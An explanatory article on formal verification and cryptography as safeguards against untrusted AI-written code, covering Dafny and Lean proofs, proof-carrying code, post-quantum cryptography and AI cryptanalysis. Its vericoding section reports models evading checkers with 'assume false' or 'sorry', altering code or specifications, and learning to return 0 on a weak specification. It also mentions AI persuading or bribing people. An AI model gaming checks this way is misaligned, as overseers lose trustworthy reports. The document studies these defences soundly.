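# Formal verification and cryptography as safeguards for AI-generated code and AI systems

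## What are formal verification and cryptography?

Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proofs to show that a program meets a written specification. Cryptography is the design of methods that stop an adversary from reading, forging or altering data. Both fields are decades older than today's AI systems. People who work on AI safety have taken them up because both can give guarantees that do not depend on trusting the author of the code, and because proponents expect those guarantees to hold however capable that author becomes.

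At some companies, AI systems now write most of the code. Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. As Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out, the filing does not define a "contribution", which could be a single line or a whole set of changes, and Anthropic concedes in it that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

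People struggle to review code as fast as AI systems write it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms and compared those that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them late or never. Coding agents, which carry out long programming tasks with little supervision, raised the number of lines written by 30 per cent. The amount of finished software showed no statistically significant increase, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. Reviews took longer, reviewers commented more, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

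One option is to have AI systems review the code too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change, and estimates that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. That is useful, but the reviewer would still have missed most of those bugs, and anyone who relies on it has to trust it as well as the code's author. By contrast, a simple program can check a proof, no matter who wrote it.

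### One function and its proof

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do or must never do. The implementation is the program's code. A proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the implementation meets the specification. A checker is a program that accepts the proof only if every step follows.

The function below finds the largest element of a list of whole numbers. It is written in Dafny, a language with its own verifier. The code follows *maximum.dfy*, a sample program in the Debian operating system's copy of Dafny, with shorter names and small changes.

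```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var n := 0;
  while n < |a|
    invariant 0 <= n <= |a|
    invariant m in a
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < n ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[n] > m { m := a[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

Here |a| is the length of the list and a[0] is its first element. The line that begins with "requires" is the precondition, which must be true before the function is called. It states that the list is not empty. The two "ensures" lines are postconditions, which must be true when the function returns. They state that the answer m is an element of the list and that no element is greater than m. The introductory guide to Dafny explains that the caller must make sure the precondition is true, while the function's code may assume the precondition and must make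 the postconditions true. Dafny checks both the caller and the function, so it also rejects any call on a list that might be empty.

Both postconditions are necessary. If the first stood alone, a function that always returned the first element would satisfy it. If the second stood alone, the sum of all the absolute values would do. Together they leave exactly one possible answer, and the Debian file includes a short theorem to that effect. Suppose m₁ and m₂ both meet the conditions. Then m₁ is in the list, so it is at most m₂, and by the same reasoning m₂ is at most m₁, so the two are equal. (The comment at the top of the file credits this to "two preconditions", where it means postconditions. Dafny does not check comments.)

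The loop is the difficult part of the proof because nobody knows in advance how many times it will run. The programmer supplies loop invariants, which are claims that must hold before the loop starts and after every pass. The important invariant here is that m is at least as large as each of the first n elements.

- At the start n is 0, so the claim covers no elements and is trivially true. The value of m is a[0], which exists because the precondition excludes the empty list.
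- Suppose the claim holds for the first n elements, and the loop looks at the next one. If that element is larger than m, it becomes the new m, and it also exceeds everything the old m exceeded. Otherwise m was already large enough. In both cases the claim now holds for n + 1 elements.
- The loop stops when n equals the length of the list. The claim then covers every element, which is the second postcondition.

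This is ordinary mathematical induction, and it deals with lists of every length at once.

The University of Maryland course notes *Hoare Triples and Dafny* explain that Dafny is based on Hoare triples. A triple {P} s {Q} is the claim that if the statement s begins in a state where P is true, and if s eventually finishes, then Q is true when it does. P is called the precondition and Q the postcondition. A program that runs forever satisfies every triple, because the claim only covers runs that finish. Dafny therefore also proves that code terminates, except in loops that the programmer has specially marked. It also proves that the code causes no run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list.

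### Testing, proving and what remains on trust

If the programmer had begun with m := 0 instead of m := a[0], the function would still return the right answer for every list that contains a positive number, so tests on such lists would all pass. But for the list −3, −7 it would return 0 instead of −3. Dafny rejects the faulty version without running it, because 0 might not be an element of the list, so the second invariant can fail before the first pass through the loop.

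More tests would probably have caught this bug, but they could not have tried every case. There are 2³²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶, lists of just ten 32-bit integers. Tests cover only a sample of these, and programmers tend to test the cases they already had in mind. In an example from Dafny's guide, a function takes x and y and returns x + y as "more" and x − y as "less", with the postcondition that "less" is below x and "more" is above it. Dafny rejects the function, though it looks correct, because y may be zero or negative. It accepts the function once the programmer adds the precondition that y is positive.

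One advantage of a test is that it runs the real program on a real machine, while a proof concerns a mathematical description of the program. The proof's guarantee also depends on the trusted computing base, which is everything unproved that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For the function above, this includes the part of Dafny that translates code into logic, the software that finds the proof, the compiler that produces machine code, the operating system and the processor. A fault in any of these can make the program misbehave even though the proof succeeded.

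A proof also does not check the specification itself. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, a comparison of AI systems at writing verified code, stress that a verified program is correct only with respect to its specification. Two lines are enough to specify a program that finds the largest element of a list, but it is unclear what the specification of a social media service would contain. In *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026), an Indian Express report on start-ups that hope to verify AI-written code automatically, Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that for some programs nobody can fully specify what "correct" means.

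### Automated verifiers and proof assistants

Dafny is an automated verifier, as is Verus, which verifies Rust code. The programmer annotates the code, the tool turns the code and annotations into logical conditions, and a solver (Z3, in Dafny's case) searches for a proof of each one. In a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, people or AI systems write the proof themselves, using whatever automation is available, and the software checks it. Automated verifiers save a great deal of labour, but Zhao and colleagues observe that they have a large trusted computing base, because the result depends on a massive solver with a known history of bugs. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks whether a proof is valid, regardless of what produced it.

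de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk by Lean's chief architect, shows the kernel at work on a definition from school mathematics: a number n is odd if some k exists with n = 2k + 1. To prove that the square of an odd number is odd, the author of the proof has to produce a suitable k for n², and 2k² + 2k works, since (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. De Moura then offers a bad proof that 3 is odd, with k = 2. That would make 3 equal to 5, and Lean rejects it. The statement is true and the proof is still worthless, which is exactly the distinction a checker has to draw. A kernel is a program too and may have bugs of its own; Lean users can export a proof and run it through several independently written kernels. De Moura leaves one job to people, which is to read the formal statement and confirm that it expresses what they meant.

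When an automated verifier rejects code, either the code violates the specification or the tool has failed to find a proof that exists. Dafny's guide illustrates the second case with an absolute-value function whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative. If a caller then asserts that the absolute value of 3 is 3, Dafny reports an error, although the assertion is true. Dafny checks the caller using only the function's postconditions, not its body, and a function that always returned 0 would satisfy the same postcondition. A stronger postcondition fixes the error. Dafny ignores the body by design so that it can check a large program one function at a time.

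### What cryptography prevents

The proof about the largest element holds for a particular piece of code, and an attacker with access to the computer can replace that code. Cryptography addresses this kind of interference, and most of its applications to software use a few basic tools.

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, whether the input is one word or a terabyte of model weights (the numbers that an AI system learns in training). There are more possible files than hashes, so different files with the same hash must exist, but a good hash function makes it infeasible to find any. Someone who records a program's hash today can therefore recompute it next year and detect a change of even one bit, as long as nobody has tampered with the recorded hash.

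A *digital signature* shows that the holder of a private key signed a message and that nobody has altered the message since. The signer computes the signature with the private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Producing a valid signature on a new message without the private key is infeasible. A program with a valid signature can still be faulty.

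*Encryption* scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Simple forms of encryption do not prevent alteration. With some ciphers, an attacker who flips one bit of the scrambled text flips the same bit of the original message, even without being able to read it. Modern systems usually add a check that detects such changes.

A *commitment* is a short value that fixes some data without revealing it. For example, a bidder in an auction can publish a commitment to a bid and reveal the bid after the deadline. The others learn nothing about the bid beforehand, and the bidder cannot change it. One common method is to hash the bid together with a long random string, publish the hash, and reveal the bid and the string later. Without the random string, a rival could hash every plausible bid and see which one matched.

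"Infeasible" has no exact meaning until somebody describes the attacker. An adversary model is that description: what the attacker can see and do, how much computation the attacker can afford, and what counts as success. A standard model for encryption takes the form of a game. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them, and has to guess which. A coin toss would be right half the time. The scheme is secure in this model if no adversary with feasible computing power can do noticeably better:

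Pr[correct guess] ≤ ½ + ε

where ε is negligibly small. The adversary may also request encryptions of any other messages it likes, so the definition already allows for an attacker with a good deal of access.

If a secret key has 128 random bits, an attacker who tries 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) keys finds the right one with probability 2⁻⁴⁸, or about one in 280 trillion. That calculation covers only guessing. For most schemes, the belief that no shortcut exists rests on a hardness assumption, an unproved claim that some mathematical problem takes more computation than anyone can muster. The definition above also leaves out some attacks, such as bribing an employee for the key or inferring it from a chip's power consumption.

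Verification and cryptography give different kinds of guarantee. A proof establishes what code does on every input its precondition allows, including hostile ones. Cryptography limits what an adversary can read, forge or change by making success difficult and unlikely. For example, a valid forged signature always exists, but it is hard to find. A signed program may still be wrong, and someone may replace a proved program before it runs. Cryptographic software can also have bugs, so it is a natural target for verification. In April 2026 the makers of the messaging service Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the non-profit that develops Lean announced a project to do this for Signal, which according to de Moura protects the messages of more than 100 million people. They intend to prove in Lean both that the protocol is sound and that the Rust code implements it.

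## Why might a proof or a cipher hold against an AI of any ability?

Most safeguards lose value as the adversary grows more capable. A human reviewer misses subtler bugs, and a filter that stops today's attacks may fail against next year's. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is an exception. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, Steve Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research, and their concern is how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. The core of the argument is short:

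- No intelligence, however great, can prove a false statement in a sound proof system.
- Checking a proof is far cheaper than finding one.
- People can therefore let an AI they do not trust write a program together with a proof that the program is safe, and use a simple checker to accept or reject the pair.

In this scheme the AI may write the code and the proof, but never the checker.

### Code that arrives with its proof

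The idea of running a stranger's code on the basis of an attached proof dates from the 1990s. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee aimed to let an operating system run programs from untrusted sources inside its core, where a misbehaving program can do the most damage. Necula presented the method in general form in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997).

1. The host, meaning the computer that will run the program, publishes a safety policy. The policy might list the parts of memory that a program may read.
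2. The producer writes the program and a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The host goes through the code it received and derives a logical statement from it, called the verification condition. If the statement is true, the code obeys the policy.
4. The host checks that the attached proof proves exactly this statement. If it does, the host runs the code and need not watch for violations.

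Suppose the policy lets a program read the bytes of a network packet and nothing else, and the host guarantees that every packet has a length n of at least 64 bytes. A program that reads byte 12 produces the condition "if n ≥ 64, then 12 < n", which is easy to prove. A program that reads byte 80 produces "if n ≥ 64, then 80 < n". This is false for a packet of 70 bytes, so no author can prove it, however clever. If the programmer adds a test so that the program reads byte 80 only when n > 80, the condition becomes "if n ≥ 64 and n > 80, then 80 < n", which is again easy to prove.

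Necula stresses that the host needs neither cryptography nor any outside authority. An attacker who alters the code on its way to the host changes the verification condition too. Either the old proof no longer fits and the host rejects the program, or it still fits and the altered program obeys the policy as well. (It may still compute the wrong answer, if the policy covers only memory.)

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this from memory access to dangerous actions in general. They imagine graphics processors that run only programs with a proof of compliance, and DNA synthesis machines that do not operate without a proof of safety.

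### How far the premises hold

A sound system by definition proves no false statements, so saying that no AI can prove a falsehood in one adds almost nothing. Someone still has to establish that the system in use is sound. Gödel showed that no consistent system rich enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so confidence in the usual foundations of mathematics comes partly from a century of use without a contradiction. Few mathematicians worry about this. A more practical danger is that whoever writes a proof quietly adds an extra assumption, since a false assumption can be used to prove anything. The host therefore has to specify the permitted assumptions in advance, as well as the policy.

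There is very good evidence that checking a solution can take little work. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Metamath, a proof system with a checker of only 300 lines of Python. The checker's running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof, while the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Factoring a number is likewise much harder than checking its factors. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He said that finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone can check the multiplication with a pencil in a few minutes.

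Easy proof checking helps only if a proof of manageable length exists. This matters for a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems*, that provable safety is the only path to AI that people can be sure of controlling. Tegmark and Omohundro base this claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, it must be possible to violate it, and a capable AI may find a way. But the theorem does not limit the length of the proof. A program can be safe even if its shortest safety proof is too long for anyone to write down, and failing to find a proof does not reveal how to violate the safety property.

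An AI might also fail to produce a proof, or pretend that it cannot. The checker then rejects the program, so the owner cannot use it but is no less safe, provided they do not get impatient and run it anyway.

The argument applies to real harm only if further premises hold. First, the checker must have no bugs. Researchers can prove part of this, and Klein and Nanz, for example, helped to build a framework for proof-carrying code whose generator of verification conditions has a machine-checked proof of soundness. Second, the statement proved must cover the harm that people care about, which no proof checker can check. Tegmark and Omohundro leave the specification to humans "assisted by AGI" (artificial general intelligence), so an untrusted system would help to write it. Finally, the mathematical model must fit the machine. If all these premises hold, the safeguard works however capable the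 AI is.

Formal verification works as long as proofs are easy to check, even if they are also easy to find. If someone discovered a fast way to find proofs, verified software would just become easier to produce. Most cryptography, by contrast, is secure only as long as an attacker cannot find a solution that would be easy to check, such as the right key. A more capable AI should therefore make verification more practical but also pose a greater threat to cryptography.

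### A cipher that no computer can break

One kind of encryption escapes this problem. The one-time pad is secure against unlimited computing power, and a message of a single bit is enough to show why. Let the message m be 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The sender and receiver have tossed a fair coin beforehand to get a secret key bit k. If k is 0, the sender transmits m unchanged, and if k is 1, the sender flips it. The receiver knows k and can undo the flip. Now suppose an eavesdropper sees the transmitted bit c, and it is 0:

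Pr[c = 0 | m = 0] = Pr[k = 0] = ½

Pr[c = 0 | m = 1] = Pr[k = 1] = ½

The eavesdropper learns nothing from seeing a 0, because a 0 was equally likely whatever the message. If she gave "yes" a probability of 90 per cent before seeing the 0, her updated probability should be (0.9 × ½) / (0.9 × ½ + 0.1 × ½), which is still 90 per cent. This result does not depend on her computing power. The same holds for a longer message if each message bit has a fresh key bit.

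Cryptographers call this unconditional security, and it requires a key that is random, secret and as long as everything the sender will ever encrypt with it. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that no cipher with a shorter key can hide messages perfectly. To send a terabyte of model weights, the two parties must first share a terabyte of key. If the sender uses a key twice, an eavesdropper can combine the two transmissions so that the key cancels out, which reveals every position where the messages differ.

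Almost all deployed cryptography therefore has only conditional security. A typical cipher protects messages of any length with one key of 128 or 256 bits. With unlimited computing power, an eavesdropper could decrypt a long message under every possible key, and in practice only the right key would give readable text. In public-key systems, the public key already contains enough information to work out the private one. The attacker's only obstacle is the amount of computation required, and nobody has proved that this amount has to be large. Such a proof would also settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether finding solutions to certain problems "is significantly harder than checking them" (Knodel, 2026, *How to Respond*). Mathematicians have worked on that question for more than fifty years without settling it. For now, cryptographers depend on assumptions that certain problems are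 hard to solve, and the main evidence for these assumptions is that many able people have tried and failed to break them.

### Faster guessing and better algorithms

Even a very advanced AI could not realistically guess a 128-bit key, because there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible keys. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, which is nearly 800 times the age of the universe. If an AI designed hardware a billion times faster, the search would still take about 11,000 years, and the defender could switch to a 256-bit key, which multiplies the work by 3.4 × 10³⁸.

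An intelligent attacker is dangerous to a cipher because it can find a method that makes most of the guesses unnecessary. People have found such methods several times without AI. For example, a mathematical attack broke SIKE, a candidate in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for new encryption standards, in about an hour on a laptop.

RSA, one of the most widely used public-key systems, has a known weakness of this type. Its public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can factor the product can get the private key. No known method can do this for keys of normal size on an ordinary computer. In 1994, however, Peter Shor published an algorithm that would do it quickly on a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations. The same approach breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative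 to RSA. Today's quantum computers are far too weak for the attack. The largest number that one has factored "without cheating" is 15, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). But an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a large enough quantum computer exists.

### Replacing the assumption

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that, as far as anyone knows, neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve efficiently. In 2024 NIST published two lattice-based post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on a secret key between two parties and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

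ML-KEM and ML-DSA both hide a secret in a set of slightly wrong equations. Suppose the secret is x = 4 and y = 7, and that all arithmetic wraps around at 17, as a clock does at 12. The true equations are 3x + 5y = 13 and 2x + 8y = 13. The owner of the secret adds small errors and publishes 14 and 12 on the right-hand sides instead. Someone who solves the published equations with school algebra gets x = 11 and y = 3, which is wrong. With two unknowns an attacker can try every small error, but with hundreds of unknowns nobody knows a feasible method. The problem amounts to finding the point of a regular grid, called a lattice, that is nearest to a given point in hundreds of dimensions. To keep keys short, both schemes generate the whole table of coefficients from relatively few numbers. This makes their lattices "structured", and an attacker might be able to exploit the regularity.

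*Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reports that two computers exchange 2,272 bytes to agree on a key with a common version of ML-KEM, the post-quantum scheme, compared with 64 bytes with elliptic curves. Even so, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that post-quantum encryption protected most of the human-initiated traffic it handled. US federal agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

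A large quantum computer would certainly break the assumption behind the older schemes. Post-quantum schemes rely on a different assumption, which has survived attack so far, but switching to them does not bring cryptography closer to unconditional security. Many organisations use hybrids, which combine an old scheme and a new one so that an attacker has to break both.

### What AI systems have found

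AI systems only recently became capable of research in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states that a year earlier language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. In July 2026 the company announced two attacks by its model Claude Mythos Preview, each of which cost about $100,000 in computing.

One was an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In about 60 hours of work, Mythos found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. The person supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert. For HAWK-256, a small version set as a challenge, the expected number of steps needed to recover the key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor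 of 67 million. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* gives the running time as about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. If the steps are comparable, the old estimate implies roughly 28,000 years on the same server. Larger HAWK keys remain impractical to attack, but they would have to double in size to regain their intended security, and short keys were much of HAWK's appeal. Its designers withdrew it from the competition, and no deployed system used it.

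The other attack was on AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. AES-128 scrambles its input in 10 rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full cipher has. Mythos made the best attack of its type on the 7-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, so nobody can carry it out, and it does not work on the full 10-round cipher.

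Mythos took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. Checking mathematics written in ordinary prose can therefore take longer than finding it. The easy checking that Tegmark and Omohundro rely on requires a formal proof.

OpenAI followed within days. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of OpenAI's model Astra solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing open problems, and the company released formal proofs in Lean. It did not report how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve (Willison, 2026). One of the ten results concerns the closest vector problem, the task of finding the lattice point nearest to a given point. It shows that even an approximate answer is hard to find, where the permitted error grows as a power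 of the number of dimensions. The result doesn't break any deployed scheme and is mildly reassuring for lattice cryptography, if anything. But it doesn't prove a scheme secure, because results of this type are about the hardest instances of a problem, and an encryption scheme also needs the randomly generated instances behind its keys to be hard.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic next announced that unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm for some of the structured lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to the company's statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the algorithm beats earlier methods only for keys much larger than any in use. For keys in use, it is much slower than known attacks, none of which is practical. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant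 encryption* (2026) reported that a panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, estimated that breaking today's standards this way would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations.

An attack can be better in theory but useless in practice if its number of steps grows more slowly than a rival's but is still larger at the key sizes people use. In a made-up example, one attack on a key of size n takes 2ⁿ steps and another takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³. At n = 512 the second attack is far slower, taking 2⁷²⁹ steps against 2⁵¹². The two are equal just below n = 1,000, and at n = 65,536 the second takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps against 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Cryptographers still worry about such results because someone may improve the attack until it is faster at real key sizes. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports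 that the review group expects improvements soon and considers it an open question whether they could ever threaten the actual standards.

Anthropic said that the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while three companion papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) had already raised doubts about the structure in June, when it criticised the reassurances about ML-KEM and quoted ML-KEM's official security analysis, which observes that the best known attacks do not use the lattice's structure. That observation covered only the attacks known at the time. Five months later, an AI system found an attack that did use the structure, though only for enormous keys.

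Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also released a formalisation of the main claims in Lean. A checker can therefore confirm that the theorems follow. Their implications for security are a separate matter, as Knodel points out, and a panel of cryptographers had to assess them.

None of these published results breaks a deployed scheme. But on 2 December 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", though without "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not name the systems. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern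 encryption.

The review group still recommends moving to post-quantum schemes, since a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also advises using hybrid schemes and designing software so that engineers can quickly replace a broken scheme. A proof needs no such backup plan, because greater mathematical ability can't make a true theorem false.

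### Going around the mathematics

One objection is that an able adversary would steal the key, or talk someone into handing it over, rather than attack the proof or the cipher. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* quotes the view that attackers very rarely target the cryptography itself, even when it is bad, and target the implementation instead. AI systems are already good at finding implementation flaws. Before Mythos found anything wrong with HAWK, it had found mistakes that programmers made when implementing the algorithms in several major cryptographic libraries.

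Even code that computes the right answer can leak its key. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) describes a simple RSA signing program that works through the secret key bit by bit and performs an extra multiplication for each 1. The more 1s in the key, the longer the program runs, so an attacker who times it learns something about the key without doing the hard mathematics. For more than a decade, researchers have used machine learning to extract keys from such measurements.

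Tegmark and Omohundro accept much of the objection. They expect advanced AI systems to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and they quote the maxim that security is only as good as its weakest link. Defenders of proofs and ciphers can reply that every route they close leaves fewer to guard. If a library is proven to implement its algorithm correctly and to have a running time that does not depend on the key, the attacker has to look elsewhere. The remaining routes also tend to be slower and riskier. A single software bug can expose millions of machines at once, whereas an attacker who bribes employees has to approach them one at a time, and any of them may report it.

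The reply is correct but incomplete, because an attacker needs only one easy route. If an attacker can trick an administrator into revealing a key in an afternoon, a proof of the encryption software delays the attack only that long. A more intelligent attacker is also better at persuasion, but still can't prove a false theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to take the most dangerous decisions away from individuals and small groups, and to build the rules into tamper-resistant hardware that checks a proof before it acts. The guarantee would then depend on how well their mathematical models describe physical devices.

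## How do AI systems write proofs about code, and how often do they succeed?

AI systems often fail to write a valid proof at the first attempt, so researchers usually have them work in a loop with a checker. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, call the task "vericoding". The name plays on "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and gets code that may have bugs. In vericoding, the model receives a formal specification and has to write both the code and the proof. The loop works as follows:

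1. A script sends the model the specification, with gaps where the code and proof belong.
2. The model fills the gaps.
3. The script searches the answer for known ways of cheating, and the verifier (Dafny, Verus or Lean) checks the completed file.
4. If the file passes both checks, the model has solved the task. If not, the script sends back the failed file with the error messages, and the model tries again.

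Bursuc and colleagues allowed five attempts on most tasks.

### Repairing a proof

Suppose the task is to add up the first n odd numbers. The total is always a perfect square (1 + 3 = 4, and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9), so the specification requires the answer n². A model might begin with this:

```
method SumOfOdds(n: nat) returns (s: int)
  ensures s == n * n
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
  {
    s := s + 2 * i + 1;
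    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The type "nat" means a whole number that is not negative. The code is correct and would pass every test, but Dafny reports that it could not prove the postcondition. After a loop, Dafny can prove facts about the variables the loop changed using only the invariants and the fact that the loop condition is now false. This loop has no invariants, so Dafny can prove that i is at least n, but s could be any number.

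The error message identifies the postcondition that failed, and the model has to work out what is missing. The value of s is 1 after one pass, 4 after two and 9 after three, so the model adds a line under the "while":

```
    invariant s == i * i
```

Dafny can prove this claim. It is true at the start because 0 = 0 × 0, and each pass preserves it because i² + 2i + 1 = (i + 1)². However, the postcondition still fails. The loop stops when i is at least n, and nothing in the proof stops i from going past n. If n is 2, the values i = 5 and s = 25 fit the invariant and end the loop, but 25 is not 2². The program never reaches those values when it runs, but Dafny needs a reason to exclude them. The model adds one more line:

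```
    invariant i <= n
```

This is true at the start because n is not negative, and each pass preserves it because a pass begins only when i is less than n. When the loop stops, i is at least n and at most n, so i equals n and s equals n². Dafny now accepts the program. The two repairs changed only the proof, not the code that runs.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, gives a real example with a function that, like Largest, finds the largest element of a list. The model's first three attempts failed. On the fourth, it added invariants much like those in Largest, and Dafny accepted the result.

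Models can also remove an error by cheating. In Dafny, the statement "assume false" makes the verifier accept a falsehood, from which it can prove anything. In Lean, "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. A model can also weaken the specification until it requires nothing. Researchers block these tricks by banning such commands and checking that the specification has not changed.

The checks are necessary because models sometimes change what they were asked to prove. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) gave models finished code with its specification and asked only for the proof. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had altered the code or the specification in 36 per cent of its failures. Some of these edits may have been honest attempts to make the proof work, but a proof about altered code or an altered specification does not show that the original code meets the original specification.

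### Learning from the checker

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it produce many answers and making the successful kinds more likely. The hard part is usually deciding which answers are successful. Companies often train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and the first model can learn to exploit the second one's mistakes. A proof checker needs no human ratings, gives the same result every time and can check hundreds of thousands of answers. Google DeepMind used a proof checker in this way to train AlphaProof, which performed at silver-medal level on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

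Tan applied the idea to Dafny with a method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of answers to the same task, and the checker's verdict gives each answer a reward r. The training program then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight answers verify and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so the training makes the successful answers more likely and the others less likely. If all eight answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. When each answer has a chance p of verifying, the chance of getting both successes and failures in a group of eight is

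1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99 per cent when p is one half, but only about 8 per cent when p is 1 per cent. A model therefore learns mostly from tasks it can already solve some of the time, and there are far fewer verified programs than ordinary programs to draw such tasks from.

In Tan's first experiment, a small, 7-billion-parameter model trained on 618 Dafny tasks. It earned a full reward for a verified program and a tenth of that for one that compiled but did not verify. Its average reward on new tasks rose from 0.02 to a peak of 0.58, but some of the specifications were so weak that useless code could satisfy them. One task, about packing cowbells into boxes, required only that the answer not be negative, and the model learned to return 0. After Tan filtered out specifications that were weak or gave away the solution, the reward peaked at 0.25 and fell to 0.10 by the end of training.

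Tan then trained a model with 30 billion parameters and let it make up to four attempts at each task, showing it error messages between attempts. The share of new tasks solved rose from 5 to 31 per cent. Tan changed the model size, the number of attempts and the training method at the same time, so any of them could explain the improvement. The model learned little about fixing failed attempts. In a sample of its work on new tasks, 87 of 90 successes came at the first attempt. During training, more than half of the runs that began with a failure went on to produce empty or nearly empty answers.

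Stronger models benefit from error messages. Xie and colleagues compared two ways of using ten attempts on a sample of 200 problems. GPT-5.5 proved 20.5 per cent of them when it started afresh each time, and 48.5 per cent after ten rounds of repair in which it saw its last failed proof and the errors. The weakest model in the comparison gained nothing from repair. Zhao and colleagues found a similar divide in Dafny. Google's Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate over 15 rounds, but OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three and would have done as well by starting afresh.

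The figures for fresh starts also show that the problems varied widely in difficulty. GPT-5.5 solved 10.5 per cent of the sample with one fresh attempt and 20.5 per cent with ten. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 1 − 0.895¹⁰, or 67 per cent. For most of the problems, then, trying again hardly helped.

### Scores on single functions

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical software. They tested nine general-purpose models on them, without any special training. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in Dafny, solving 67.5 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5 did best in Verus, with 30.9 per cent, and in Lean, with 17.9 per cent. The paper's headline figures of 82 per cent for Dafny, 44 for Verus and 27 for Lean are higher because they count every task that at least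 one of the nine models solved.

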